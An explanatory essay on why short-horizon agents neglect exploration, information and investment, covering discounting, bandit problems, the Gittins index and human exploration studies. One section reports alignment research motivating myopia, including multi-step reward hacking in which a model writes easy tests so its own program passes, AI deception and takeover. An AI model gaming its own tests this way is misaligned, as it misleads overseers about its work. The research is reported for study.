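# Why short-horizon agents neglect exploration, information and investment

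## Short horizons and the investments they leave out

A short-horizon agent, also called a myopic agent, is a decision-maker, artificial or human, whose objective includes only the near consequences of its actions. Much of what makes an agent effective, such as trying an unfamiliar option, asking a question, running an experiment or writing a reusable tool, has immediate drawbacks and later benefits. An agent whose objective includes the drawbacks but not the benefits has no reason to do these things. Researchers study this problem mainly in reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which programs learn from rewards, though economists know a related pattern in people as present bias.

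### Rewards, episodes and horizons

Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto set out the standard vocabulary in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of their textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2018). An *agent* chooses actions one step at a time. After each action, its environment returns a new situation and a number called the *reward*. A *policy* is a rule that gives each action a probability in each situation, and the agent learns by changing its policy in response to experience. Some activities, such as games of chess or trips through a maze, divide naturally into separate runs called *episodes*. Each episode starts afresh, regardless of what happened in the last.

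The agent's goal is to collect as much reward as possible over time. Sutton and Barto make this exact by defining the *return*, a sum of future rewards in which later ones weigh less:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

The *discount factor* γ is a number from 0 to 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. At γ = 0.5, the third reward in the series counts for a quarter of its value. At γ = 0, only the first reward, R₁, counts, and the textbook calls this case myopic.

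One of the chapter's examples is a robot that collects empty soda cans in an office. When its battery is low, it can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or return to its base and recharge, which earns nothing. The chapter leaves most of the quantities as symbols, but suppose searching yields two cans a step and waiting yields half a can. Suppose also that searching on a low battery has an even chance of running it flat, which carries a reward of −3. The average next reward is then 0.5 for waiting, 0 for recharging and −0.5 for searching, so a robot with γ = 0 waits. Waiting doesn't change the battery level, so the robot faces the same choice at every later step and keeps waiting indefinitely.

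Looking two steps ahead is enough to make the robot recharge, since recharging and then searching yields 2 cans, while waiting twice yields 1. If each search from a full battery has an even chance of leaving it low, the robot that recharges gets two searches per charge on average, so it collects four cans every three steps, compared with one and a half for the robot that waits. If the robot discounts future rewards instead of looking a fixed number of steps ahead, recharging is the better choice when γ is above 2/7, or about 0.29.

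An agent's *horizon* is how far ahead it counts consequences. Consequences can stop counting after a certain step, or they can count for gradually less, as under discounting. In that case, Samiei, Precup and Masset (2026), in *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, use the common but rough rule of thumb 1/(1−γ), which gives ten steps at γ = 0.9 and a hundred at 0.99. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines the effective horizon as the number of steps that hold all but a chosen fraction of the total weight. By that definition, covering 95 percent of the weight at γ = 0.9 takes 29 steps.

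### A cost now and a benefit later

The robot's trip to the charger has the form that all these neglected investments share. An action costs c now, in reward spent or forgone, and brings a benefit b after a delay of d steps. For an agent that discounts, the action is worth taking when

γᵈb > c.

An agent with an abrupt horizon of H steps invests if b > c when the benefit arrives within H steps, but only if 0 > c when it arrives later. If the benefit arrives later and c is positive, the agent rejects the investment however large b is. If c is zero, it is indifferent and may invest by chance. Discounting reduces a late benefit without removing it, so the benefit can still justify the investment. For example, an investment that lowers reward by 1 now and raises it by 3 after ten steps is just worth making at γ = 0.9, where the benefit counts as 1.05, but not at γ = 0.8, where it counts as 0.32.

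Samiei and colleagues illustrate the switch with a fork in a path. The left branch gives a reward of 10 at once. The right branch leads to a reward of 200, which is worth 200γ⁴ at the fork, so going right is the better choice once γ exceeds about 0.47. In a second fork, the right branch gives nothing, then 50, then −50. An agent with γ between roughly 0.3 and 0.7 goes right because it values the gain but discounts much of the loss that follows. Agents with shorter or longer horizons go left and take the 10. Lengthening a short horizon slightly can therefore make behavior worse, even though lengthening it further would make behavior better.

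Marcus Hutter observes in *General Discounting versus Average Reward* (2006) that for any effective horizon, some task needs a longer one. A horizon can also be too long. In Hutter's example, an agent may collect a one-time reward of (k−1)/k at any step k, so waiting always raises the reward slightly. The longer the horizon, the later the best time to collect, and in the limit the agent waits forever and earns nothing.

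### Where the boundary can fall

An agent's horizon may end after a single *step*, and designers decide what counts as a step. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a paper on short-sighted training, gives a turn of dialogue and a single web request as natural choices. With a horizon this short, the agent has no incentive to take a detour that helps only in later steps. If each web request is rewarded only for its immediate result, an agent filling in a form gains nothing by first opening the page that explains the form.

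The horizon for chatbots has often been a single conversational turn. Developers commonly train them by reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards a model according to people's judgments of its replies. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) argue in *CollabLLM* that this mainly rewards the immediate reply and so weakens the incentive to ask for clarification. In their example, a user wants an engaging article, and the model can either draft a conclusion straight away or ask whether the conclusion should keep the tone of the introduction. Asking produces no text that turn but leads to a better draft in the next. Wu and colleagues lengthen the horizon by simulating the next few turns and scoring the reply on how the conversation goes.

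Some of the benefits that come after a conversation ends go to the user. Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, point out that ratings of a reply are weak evidence of whether the exchange strengthened or weakened the user's abilities. They cite a year-long study of cancer specialists in which early productivity gains from AI came with a gradual loss of expertise. A reply that makes a student work out the last step alone is an investment in the student, but ratings taken immediately may record only the student's annoyance.

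An agent whose horizon ends with the current *task* can still ask questions and take detours, provided they help before the task ends. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* defines an episode as the set of actions that share a reward, which need not match a single transcript. In the usual training of language models, one reward arrives at the end of the episode and covers everything in it. An agent with this horizon neglects tools that mostly help with later tasks. For example, suppose a script takes twenty minutes to write and saves five minutes on this task and on each similar task afterwards. Writing it breaks even on the fourth task, but counts as a loss of fifteen minutes under an objective that includes only the first.

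The widest of the four boundaries is the agent's working life. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter sets the horizon equal to the agent's lifetime if that is known, and otherwise interprets γ as the probability of surviving each cycle. Such an agent is farsighted by ordinary standards, but it still has no reason to run an experiment whose result only its successors could use, or to spend its last hour recording which approaches failed.

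### Failures that resemble short-sightedness

An agent that never makes a worthwhile investment may have a perfectly long horizon and some other defect, and the remedy depends on which.

An agent may fail to invest because it cannot carry the investment through. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of language-model agents on long tasks, describes how small error rates compound. An agent that gets each step right 99 percent of the time completes a hundred steps without an error in only 37 percent of attempts. The survey also reports on Vending-Bench, a test in which an agent runs a simulated vending-machine business. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs in which it fell into a loop and seldom recovered. A longer horizon would change little for such an agent, since its objective already includes the profit it fails to make.

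A robot can also fail to recharge out of ignorance. If it has never come across the charging base, or believes the charger is broken, it will not go there at any value of γ. Its estimate of b is wrong, and telling it the truth corrects the behavior, whereas the same information does not change what a robot with γ = 0 does.

Neglect of exploration is hardest to recognize in a planner that looks far ahead but treats its present beliefs as fixed. Suppose a familiar option gives a reward of 0.5 each time, and an untried option has an estimated reward of 0.4 that is very uncertain. A planner that uses only those two figures to plan its next hundred choices will pick the familiar option every time. It ignores the possibility that trying the other option once would change the estimate, and therefore the remaining ninety-nine choices.

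A long horizon and an objective that values information therefore both matter, and neither is enough alone. *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for rho-POMDPs* (2026) compared an agent that planned only for reward with one that also valued reducing uncertainty. In two tasks that required several observations, a diagnosis problem and a choice among uncertain options, the agents behaved identically at γ = 0.9. At γ = 0.99, the agent that valued reducing uncertainty had a success rate 7 percentage points higher in the first task and 22 points higher in the second. In a simpler task with a single observation action, both agents nearly always succeeded at every γ tested.

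### Myopic training and myopic reasoning

So far, the horizon has been a property of an objective. For a trained system, it could mean either the span over which training gives reward or the span over which the finished system reasons. The essay *Open Problems with Myopia* (2021) distinguishes myopic training from myopic cognition, and argues that the first may produce the second but does not guarantee it.

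Its example is a button that gives an agent +1 in the current episode and −10 in the next. An agent that cares only about the current episode should press it. But suppose the agent reasons that its predecessors think as it does, so if it presses, they probably pressed too. Each agent gets 1 − 10 = −9 if they all press, and 0 if none do. An agent persuaded by this reasoning doesn't press the button, even though its objective covers only the current episode.

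In their basic training, language models learn to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, which looks like a horizon of one step. But the next word often depends on where the text is going, so looking ahead can improve prediction. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, gave models of the Qwen-3 family sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the choice between "a" and "an" depends on a noun still to come. They found features inside the models that represent "accountant". Switching these off made "an" less likely, and amplifying them made it more likely. Only models with 14 billion parameters or more chose the article reliably, and even the large ones seldom planned far ahead when completing rhymed couplets.

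A model's internal state can also contain information about a later word that doesn't affect the output. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, could read the coming rhyme from the internal state at the end of a couplet's first line in three model families. When they replaced that state with one from a run with a different target rhyme, Gemma-3-27B switched to the new rhyme in up to 63 percent of samples, but the swap had almost no effect in every other model. Next-token training also sometimes produces the expected short-sightedness. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) describes a route-finding puzzle on a star-shaped graph in which models trained this way learn local shortcuts and never learn to look ahead.

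The plans in these experiments are only a few words long, a much smaller scale than building a tool for next month, but the results show that a model's foresight can't be inferred from its training horizon. Training can also remove foresight that a model already had, because each investment the model makes lowers its reward inside the boundary by c. In *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-Turn LLM Reasoning* (2025), for example, a pretrained model revised its answer over successive turns, whereas a model trained by reinforcement learning on single turns repeated its first answer and ignored the feedback.

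### Why alignment researchers want myopia

Researchers in AI alignment, who study how to make AI systems do what their developers intend, have a reason to keep agents' horizons short rather than lengthen them. *Open Problems with Myopia* describes deception as "sacrificing reward now for reward later". Investment also fits that description, so a short horizon that discourages deception can also discourage investment.

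Farquhar and colleagues study multi-step reward hacking, in which a system earns high reward through a sequence of actions that its designers would reject if they understood it. In one of their examples, a model writes tests for a program and then writes the program. If reward from the second step reinforces choices made in the first, the model learns to write easy tests because they make the program easier to write. Their method removes this incentive by optimizing each step separately, which works even when nobody can detect the trick. To make up for the lost foresight, it adds an overseer's forecast of how useful each action will be. An abrupt horizon works better here than discounting because it guarantees that rewards past the boundary have no influence. Redwood Research similarly argues that an AI takeover would require many coordinated actions, and so would be nearly impossible for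 a system that optimized for the result of only one.

The protection is incomplete, because a system can still cheat within a single step and, as the button shows, a system trained myopically may not reason myopically. The boundary that makes a scheme unprofitable also makes an honest experiment with the same c and b unprofitable. Farquhar and colleagues accept that their method may reduce performance. They doubt that it could have found "Move 37", which the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol and which top players at first took for a blunder, and they do not recommend the method for current systems. *Behaviorist RL reward functions lead to scheming* rules it out mainly "for capabilities reasons". Whether developers can accept myopia depends on how much the lost investments were worth. For anything an agent might learn, that depends first on how many later choices could have used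 it.

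## How the value of information depends on the choices that remain

Ronald Howard, a pioneer of decision analysis, set out the standard way to put a price on knowledge in *Information Value Theory* (1966). In Howard's example, a construction company is bidding for a contract that goes to the lowest bidder, and a spy offers to reveal the lowest competing bid. If the company hears the figure first, it can bid just below it, or stay out if the job would lose money at that price. The most it should pay the spy is the profit it expects when it hears the figure and then bids, minus the profit it expects from the best bid it can make in ignorance. For an unknown fact X, an action a and a payoff U, this is

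value of information = E[maxₐ E(U | a, X)] − maxₐ E(U | a),

where E is an average over everything the agent considers possible. In the first term the agent learns X before it acts, and in the second it acts without knowing X. The difference is never negative, because the agent can always ignore what it learned. It is zero if no possible answer would change the action. Lizzeri, Shmaya and Yariv (2024), in *Disentangling Exploration from Exploitation*, state the same principle by saying that valuable information is actionable.

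An experiment at the last choice has no informational value because its result arrives when no decision is left to improve. A myopic agent evaluates every choice as if it were the last, so it values an experiment's result at zero even when a thousand choices remain.

### One safe arm and one unknown arm

In a *bandit problem*, an agent repeatedly chooses among options, called *arms*, whose average payoffs it doesn't know and can learn only by trying them. Suppose there are two arms. The safe arm pays 0.5 each time. The unknown arm either pays 1 every time or pays 0 every time, and the agent puts the chance that it pays 1 at 0.3. Trying the unknown arm once reveals which it pays.

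The trial pays 0.3 on average, so it costs 0.2 compared with the safe arm. (This is also the smallest payment that would make a myopic agent willing to try.) Afterwards the agent takes 1 at every choice if the arm proved good and goes back to 0.5 if it did not, for an average of 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65. Each later choice is thus worth 0.15 more than before. With N choices left, counting the present one, the trial's net gain is

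0.15(N − 1) − 0.2.

The trial's net value is −0.2 at the last choice, −0.05 with two choices left and +0.10 with three, so it is worthwhile when at least three choices remain. With a hundred choices left, an agent that skips the trial to avoid losing 0.2 misses 14.85 in later gains.

If the choices never end but the agent discounts them, the later ones have a total weight of γ + γ² + … = γ/(1−γ). The trial is then worthwhile if 0.15γ/(1−γ) exceeds 0.2, which requires γ above 0.2/0.35, or about 0.57.

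An arm that is less likely to be good needs a longer horizon to be worth trying. If the chance that the arm is good is only 0.1, trying it lowers the expected reward of the current choice by 0.4 and raises that of each later choice by 0.05. The agent breaks even with nine choices left and gains from N = 10, or when γ is above about 0.89. For any chance p below one half, the condition is N > 1/p − 1, so an arm with a one-in-a-hundred chance is worth trying only if at least a hundred choices remain. Replacing N by 1/(1−γ), the usual rule of thumb for an agent's horizon, gives the exact condition for discounted choices. A moderately short horizon therefore suppresses exploration of only the less promising arms. With five choices left, the agent should try any arm with a better than one-in-six chance of being good and pass over the rest.

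Delaying an observation never helps in this problem. Krueger, Evans and colleagues (2020) make the general point in *Active Reinforcement Learning*, which considers agents that incur a penalty each time they observe their reward. An agent that chooses not to observe now will have the same beliefs at the next step and one fewer choice in which to use what it learns. The value of the information can only fall, so the best plan is to observe for a while and then stop for good.

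### Backward induction over beliefs

Most trials are less conclusive. If a drug fails in one patient, it may still be the better drug, and the value of the trial depends on what the doctor would do after each possible result, including whether to try again. *Backward induction* handles this by solving the last choice first and then working back. It treats the agent's belief as part of its situation, since the belief is what an experiment changes. Lauri, Atanasov and colleagues (2016), in *Myopic Policy Bounds for Information Acquisition POMDPs*, give the calculation for robots that gather information. In simplified notation it is

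Vₖ(b) = maxₐ [r(b, a) + γ E Vₖ₋₁(b′)].

Here k is the number of choices left, b is the agent's current belief, r is the average immediate reward, and b′ is the agent's belief after seeing the result. V₀ is zero.

For the two arms, with no discounting, the last choice is worth 1 if the agent has found the unknown arm to be good and 0.5 otherwise. With two choices left and the unknown arm still untried, trying it is worth 0.3 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.95 and staying with the safe arm is worth 1, so the agent stays. With three left, trying is worth 0.3 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 1 = 1.6 and staying is worth 1.5, so the agent tries the unknown arm. The advantage of trying is 0.10, as before.

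In the formula, a myopic agent sets k = 1 at every choice, which removes the future term. A farsighted planner with fixed beliefs keeps that term but uses b instead of b′, so it never tries the unknown arm either.

Exact backward induction quickly comes to require a lot of computation, because the number of possible beliefs grows with every arm and every trial. For three treatments and a hundred patients, it takes about 1.1 billion evaluations, according to a formula in Villar, Bowden and Wason's *Multi-armed Bandit Models for the Optimal Design of Clinical Trials* (2015).

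### The Gittins index

In a 1974 paper, Gittins and Jones proved that when the choices never end and future rewards are discounted, an agent can choose optimally by scoring each arm without looking at the others and always playing the arm with the highest score. This score is now called the *Gittins index*.

Scully and Terenin (2025), in *The Gittins Index*, explain the Gittins index as a comparison between an uncertain option and an equivalent certain one. If the only alternative to an arm is a safe arm with a certain payoff, the index is the payoff at which the agent is indifferent to which arm it plays first. *Practical Calculation of Gittins Indices for Multi-armed Bandits* (2019) computes the index this way and shortens the calculation by using the fact that once the safe arm is the better choice, it remains so, because the agent learns nothing from playing it. When a sure payoff is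 actually available, the best rule is to experiment while the index is above that payoff (*Rationally Biased Learning*, 2017).

*The Gittins Index for a Transparent One-Armed Bandit* (2026) gives an equivalent definition, the highest discounted average reward that an agent can get from the arm by choosing well when to stop. With the unknown arm, the agent should stop after a 0 and continue forever after a 1. The discounted reward is then p/(1−γ) on average, the discounted number of plays is 1 + pγ/(1−γ), and the index is their ratio:

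G = p / (1 − γ(1−p)).

For p = 0.3, the index at γ = 0 is 0.3, the arm's average payoff. It reaches 0.5 at γ = 0.57, where the agent is indifferent between the two arms, and rises to 0.81 at γ = 0.9 and 0.98 at γ = 0.99. The difference between the index and the average payoff measures how much the agent should give up to learn. Villar and colleagues calculate that the index cuts the billion evaluations to about 4,900, a number that doesn't grow with the number of treatments.

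The theorem holds only if the arms are independent and each arm stays unchanged while the agent plays another. A fixed end date breaks the second condition, because each choice leaves fewer chances to use what the agent could learn from the arms it didn't play. Villar and colleagues therefore use the Whittle index, a relative of the Gittins index that is calculated over only the remaining choices. It isn't always optimal but usually comes close.

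The figures show how exploration should decrease as the end approaches. Each treatment either works or fails in a patient, and before any trials every success rate is equally likely. The last row shows greedy choice, where the index equals the expected success rate.

| Patients left to treat | Untested treatment | 1 success, 2 failures | 5 successes, 5 failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endless, γ = 0.99 | 0.870 | 0.673 | 0.650 |
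| 80 | 0.856 | 0.655 | 0.638 |
| 40 | 0.811 | 0.607 | 0.608 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.400 | 0.500 |

A treatment with one success and two failures has a lower expected success rate than one with five successes and five failures. With 80 patients left, the first treatment is still the better choice because so little is known about it. With 40 left, the second is slightly better, and for the final patient it is much better.

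Villar and colleagues also simulated trials of 148 patients with two treatments, whose true success rates were 0.3 and 0.5. On average, random assignment cured 59 patients, greedy choice 68 and the Whittle index 71. Giving every patient the better treatment would be expected to cure 74. The results of greedy choice varied much more from trial to trial, because after an unlucky start it can keep assigning patients to the worse treatment.

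The Whittle index also had a serious drawback. It gave only a 28 percent chance of showing statistically that the better treatment was better, compared with 81 percent under random assignment, because it put so few patients on the other treatment. The index maximizes cures among the 148 patients, but a firm result would mostly help people treated after the trial, whose cures fall outside the index's horizon.

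### When a little information is worth nothing

An agent can count every remaining choice and still undervalue information if it assesses each piece separately. Suppose the agent must now pick one of the two arms and keep it for all its remaining choices, but may first buy a report on the unknown arm that is correct with probability q. A favorable report raises the chance that the arm is good from 0.3 to

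0.3q / (0.3q + 0.7(1−q)).

The agent switches arms only if this is above 0.5, which requires q to be above 0.7. A report that is at most 70 percent accurate is worth nothing, because the agent would keep the safe arm either way. Above 70 percent, the report adds 0.5q − 0.35 to each choice, which is 0.05 at 80 percent accuracy and the full 0.15 at 100 percent.

Now suppose that two reports are on sale, each 65 percent accurate, with independent errors. Neither is worth anything alone. If both are favorable, the chance that the arm is good rises to about 0.60 and the agent switches, so the pair is worth about 0.02 per choice. At a price of 0.1 each, the two reports pay for themselves over ten choices. An agent that values one report at a time will never buy the first, and lengthening its horizon doesn't help, because a single report adds nothing to any of the choices.

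Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz identified the general pattern in 1984, showing that under apparently broad conditions the first small amount of information has a marginal value of zero. Chade and Schlee (2000) explain in *Increasing Returns in the Value of Information* that free information never does harm, so if its value starts out flat, it must later rise at an increasing rate unless the information is useless. Economists call this failure of diminishing returns a *nonconcavity*. *A tight sufficient condition for Radner-Stiglitz nonconcavity in the value of information* gives a condition for the flat start that depends only on the kind of information available, not on the decision-maker's preferences.

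Whether the flat start occurs depends on how one measures a small amount of information. Whitmeyer (2024), in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, measures it by how far it moves beliefs on average, and lets the decision-maker choose the most useful information of each amount. Information then has diminishing returns, and even the first small amount has a positive value. In the example, a report that is barely better than a coin toss is worth nothing, but a 2 percent chance of a definite answer is worth 0.02 × 0.15 = 0.003 per choice. Whitmeyer also finds that if the information takes its least useful form, the first small amount is almost always worthless. Agents that learn by trial seldom get to choose the form. A single noisy result usually moves beliefs a little, which is the least useful form for a small amount of information.

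Krueger and colleagues found this problem in bandits where the agent pays a fee each time it observes its reward. One more observation rarely changes which arm looks best, so a greedy agent estimates the observation's value as too low or zero and stops observing too early. They propose valuing observations in batches instead. The agent estimates how many more observations it would need to change which arm looks best, then compares the total fee for that batch with the loss it expects if it commits to the arm that looks best now. In their experiments, this rule came close to the best alternative but never beat it, and it was more robust than the others to changes in the fee.

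Valuing pieces separately can also put them in the wrong order. Scully and Terenin illustrate this with the *Pandora's box* problem, in which an agent may pay to open boxes one at a time and keeps the contents of only one. Suppose the agent already has an open box worth 10 and can open two others for a fee of 1 each. Box A holds 14 with probability 1/2, box B holds 18 with probability 1/5, and each is otherwise empty. If the agent considers only the next opening, A looks better, with an expected gain of 1 compared with 0.6 for B. But if it opens A first and finds 14, it will stop and miss the chance of 18, because B is no longer worth the fee. Opening B first yields 11.4 on average after fees, while opening A first yields 11.3. The Gittins indices, 13 for B and 12 for A, give the right order. The loss is small in this example, but Scully and Terenin note that it can be arbitrarily large in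 others.

### Greed for reward and greed for information

An agent can be greedy about information rather than reward, choosing at each step the observation that will most reduce its uncertainty, without planning later ones. *Optimal and Myopic Information Acquisition* (Liang, Mu and Syrgkanis, 2018) shows that this short-sightedness is often harmless. The decision-maker might be a voter who reads several news outlets before an election. Each outlet gives a noisy reading of the difference between the candidates, the outlets' biases may be related, and the voter learns nothing from the payoff until the end.

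When the noise and the voter's initial beliefs are normally distributed, the greedy rule is optimal from the start if the voter takes in a large enough batch of readings each period, or if reading one outlet doesn't change the relative usefulness of the others. In nearly all other cases, the optimal plan becomes greedy after a finite number of periods. These results hold for any payoff function and discount factor, provided that every source is necessary for learning the answer.

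The greedy rule fails when readings are much more useful together than apart. For example, a reading that mixes the truth with an unknown bias is of little use until the agent also measures the bias. Liang and colleagues show that this effect fades as readings accumulate, because the agent's beliefs about the separate unknowns become nearly independent. After that, the best next reading is generally also part of the best next pair.

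When sources are redundant, a greedy agent, which always takes the most informative next reading, can stay on a poor source forever. One of their examples amounts to measuring a quantity with three instruments. The first reads half the quantity, the second reads the quantity plus an unknown bias, and the third reads the quantity minus the same bias. All three have random noise with a variance of 1. If the agent's uncertainty about the bias has a variance above 3, the first instrument gives the best single reading, so the greedy agent uses it. Those readings reveal nothing about the bias, so the first instrument remains the best single choice at every later step. Averaging one reading from each biased instrument would cancel the bias and give four times as much precision as two readings from the first. The greedy agent eventually learns the quantity, but at a quarter of the speed it would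 with the biased pair.

Greedy calculations can also reduce the planning ahead that an agent has to do. Lauri and colleagues prove that in certain sensing problems, two greedy calculations with suitably adjusted rewards give a lower and an upper bound on the best action. When the bounds coincide, as they do for a large share of beliefs, a robot needs no further planning.

In a bandit, by contrast, the same action earns the reward and provides the information, so an agent greedy for reward also limits what it learns. Lizzeri and colleagues study a problem that separates the two. An investor puts money into one of two projects and, separately, divides a fixed amount of attention between them. When the investor can divide attention freely, regardless of where the money goes, they should always fund the project that currently looks better, because research doesn't require giving up any return.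 If even part of the attention can go to the unfunded project, the investor ends up with the better project in the long run, which an optimal player of an ordinary bandit may not.

The investor still has to decide where to direct that attention, and it may be most useful on the weaker project. If one project is much more likely to succeed, good news about the other may be the most likely reason to move the money.

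### The Horizon Task

People explore more when they have more choices left. Robert Wilson and colleagues introduced the standard test, the Horizon Task, in 2014. A player chooses between two slot machines that pay between 1 and 100 points. The machines' average payoffs differ by 4 to 30 points, and each machine's payoffs have a standard deviation of 8. For the first four choices of each game, the player is told which machine to play, either each machine twice or one machine once and the other three times. The player then gets either one or six free choices.

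Researchers compare the first free choice in the two kinds of game. The player has the same kind of evidence in both, but only in the longer game can the result improve a later choice. The 2014 experiment distinguished two ways of exploring. In *directed* exploration, the player favors the machine with fewer samples. In *random* exploration, the player's choices become noisier and depend less on which machine has paid more. The model that separates them gives the probability of choosing one machine over the other as

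1 / (1 + exp[−(ΔR + αΔI + s)/η]).

ΔR is the difference in the average payoffs seen so far, and s is a preference for the left or right side. ΔI is 1 if the machine has fewer samples than the other, −1 if it has more and 0 if they are equal. The *information bonus* α is how many points novelty is worth to the player. With α = 5, the player treats the less familiar machine as if its average payoff were 5 points higher. The larger the noise η, the less all these differences affect the choice.

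Wilson and colleagues found that both the bonus and the noise were larger in the long games. *Random Exploration is Random* (Luo, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) confirmed this by pooling several studies, with 1,392 participants aged 10 to 74 and about 169,000 games. With six free choices ahead, participants gave a larger information bonus to the less familiar machine. Their choices were also noisier, whether or not they had been instructed to sample the machines equally.

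Some of this noise might have been a pattern too complicated for the simple model, so Luo and colleagues trained neural networks to predict the choices. The networks fitted the behavior considerably better, but a gap between the two kinds of game remained. Without the player's identity as an input, they correctly predicted 81 percent of first free choices in short games and 73 percent in long ones. Adding it narrowed the gap to 6 percentage points. The gap was already 7.5 points in participants' first games, so people were responding to the number of choices ahead before repeated play could have taught them to.

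Within the long games, choices became more predictable as the end approached, as expected if exploration fades. But even the sixth and last free choice was less predictable than the only free choice in a short game, even though its result could not inform any later choice. The network predicted all six choices from the four instructed ones, without data on what the player had won in between. This should have made later choices harder to predict, so the rise in predictability is more convincing, but it may also partly explain why the sixth choice was less predictable than the choice in a short game.

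Luo and colleagues conclude that much of the extra noise is probably random, though they didn't measure attention, boredom or where people looked, any of which might explain part of it. An exact solution by backward induction would need no randomness, but random choice takes little computation, and a player can adjust it knowing only roughly how many choices are left.

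## When greedy choice fails to learn, and when it learns anyway

An agent that places no value on information still gets some, because every choice has a result that it can remember and use later. The claim that short-sighted agents don't learn therefore holds only when the results they happen to see are not the ones they need. This is true in many settings, but not all.

### One unlucky sample

An agent chooses between two arms that pay either 1 or 0. The good arm pays 1 with probability 0.6 and the bad arm with probability 0.4. The agent tries each arm once, and from then on plays the arm with the higher average so far. With probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, the good arm pays 0 on its first trial and the bad arm pays 1. The bad arm's average will fall toward 0.4, but after one success it can never fall to 0, which is the good arm's average, so the agent plays the bad arm forever.

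Researchers measure the damage by *regret*, the reward lost compared with always playing the best arm. This agent loses 0.2 per choice in at least 16 percent of cases, so its expected regret is at least 0.032 per choice, or 320 after 10,000 choices. Its regret is *linear*, meaning that it grows in proportion to the number of choices. With the best bandit algorithms, regret grows only with the logarithm of that number. Increasing the number of choices from 1,000 to 10,000 multiplies linear regret by ten and logarithmic regret by about 1.3.

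A greedy agent can still settle on the bad arm when it starts with more data. If it starts with ten samples of each arm, the chance that the good arm fails all ten times is only about 1 in 10,000. *Bandit Social Learning* (Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2023) shows that the risk of settling on the bad arm is much higher than this, because the good arm only has to look slightly worse than the bad one. The paper studies customers who arrive one at a time, read all earlier reviews, choose one of two products and leave a review. Each customer chooses only once and has no reason to explore for the benefit of later ones, so together they behave like a single greedy agent.

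Suppose the two products satisfy 55 and 50 percent of buyers, and each starts with 100 reviews. The better product has about a 4 percent chance of starting with 46 or fewer favorable reviews. If that happens, no later customer will buy it as long as the other product's rating stays above 46 percent, which is more likely than not because that product satisfies 50 percent of its buyers. Greedy choice corrects overestimates, because customers keep buying and reviewing the overrated product, but it doesn't correct underestimates, because nobody buys the underrated one.

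If there are N initial samples of each product and the difference in quality is small compared with 1/√N, the probability that no customer ever chooses the better product is at least on the order of 1/√N. A hundred times as much initial data therefore lowers this minimum only tenfold. The risk falls much faster once there is enough data to tell the products apart.

Accurate beliefs don't prevent the failure either. Suppose there are no reviews yet, but customers know the correct odds of each product being good or bad, and on those odds they expect a satisfaction rate of 0.6 from the first and 0.5 from the second. Banihashem and colleagues prove that the chance that nobody ever tries the second product is at least 0.1, the difference between the two expectations. Customers revise this difference as reviews arrive, but correct updating keeps its average at 0.1. They try the second product only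 once the difference has fallen to zero or below, so the cases in which they try it add nothing positive to the average. The remaining cases must therefore contribute at least 0.1, and because the difference can never exceed 1, their total probability must be at least 0.1.

In some of those cases the second product is worse, and neglecting it loses nothing. But for a broad class of initial beliefs, it is better often enough that expected regret grows linearly. An optimal player who discounts the future may also abandon the better arm for good, but only when the expected future gain from more trials no longer justifies the immediate loss.

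### A few optimists

One remedy is to give uncertain options the benefit of the doubt. An optimist in this model rates a product at

average rating + √(η/n),

where n is the number of reviews and η sets the degree of optimism. Suppose the worse product now has 10,000 reviews and a rating of 0.50, while the better one still has 100 reviews and a rating of 0.46. At η = 1, the optimist's scores are 0.51 and 0.56, so the optimist buys the better product. At η = 0.1, they are 0.503 and 0.492, and the better product remains neglected.

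Banihashem and colleagues show that the probability of failure can shrink exponentially as η grows, but for any fixed η it stays above zero and expected regret still grows linearly. UCB1, a standard bandit algorithm, avoids this by increasing η with the logarithm of the number of choices made. Pessimistic customers, however pessimistic they are, subtract the extra term instead of adding it and fail about as often as customers who use the plain average. In simulations with 1,000 customers and quality differences of 10 and 2 percentage points, failures were common, and they were more common when customers were less optimistic.

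A small share of optimists is enough to prevent most of the loss from greedy choice. They buy the better product often enough to make its rating accurate, and then everyone else buys it too. If a share q of customers are optimists, the loss from waiting for enough of them is proportional to η/q. If their optimism is strong enough, regret grows only logarithmically even when q is a small constant. The optimists bear the losses from buying products that look worse, and most of the benefit goes to other people. If there are too few optimists, a platform can pay customers to explore, and the designer of an artificial agent can add a novelty bonus to its reward.

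### Several choices for each agent

Those customers each had a horizon of one choice. People who make several choices have some reason to explore for their own benefit, and these small amounts of exploration might be expected to add up. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins, 2026) studies a series of agents that each make m choices. Every agent sees all earlier results and plans its own m choices optimally. One example is people who try a few prompts on an AI system and share what worked. Each use of an arm carries a small penalty, and agents may skip a choice.

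For any fixed m, the agents still have a positive probability of abandoning the better arm after a limited number of trials, and their expected regret is linear. For example, if the first arm succeeds half the time and the agents initially consider every success rate equally likely for the second, five failures in a row lower the second arm's expected success rate to 1/7. Even if an agent with five choices then tried it four times and succeeded each time, the expected rate would rise only to 5/11, which is still below one half. The agent therefore doesn't try it, and neither does the next agent, which has the same evidence and the same number of choices. An arm with a true success rate of 0.6 fails five times in a row about 1 percent of the time, and the agents may give up on it sooner.

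When episodes are longer, it takes a longer run of bad luck for learning to fail. Banihashem and colleagues prove a lower bound on the failure probability that shrinks exponentially with the episode length m, but how the actual probability changes with m is an open question. The failure occurs whether agents care about the sum of their results, the best one or the worst one.

The agents do learn in some special cases. If payoffs are fixed and an agent with two choices cares only about the better result, the first agent tries both arms and everyone afterwards knows which is better. If payoffs are random, agents must use every choice, and only the best result counts, then an agent that has already succeeded is indifferent to its remaining choices. When it picks among the arms at random, it unintentionally explores for later agents.

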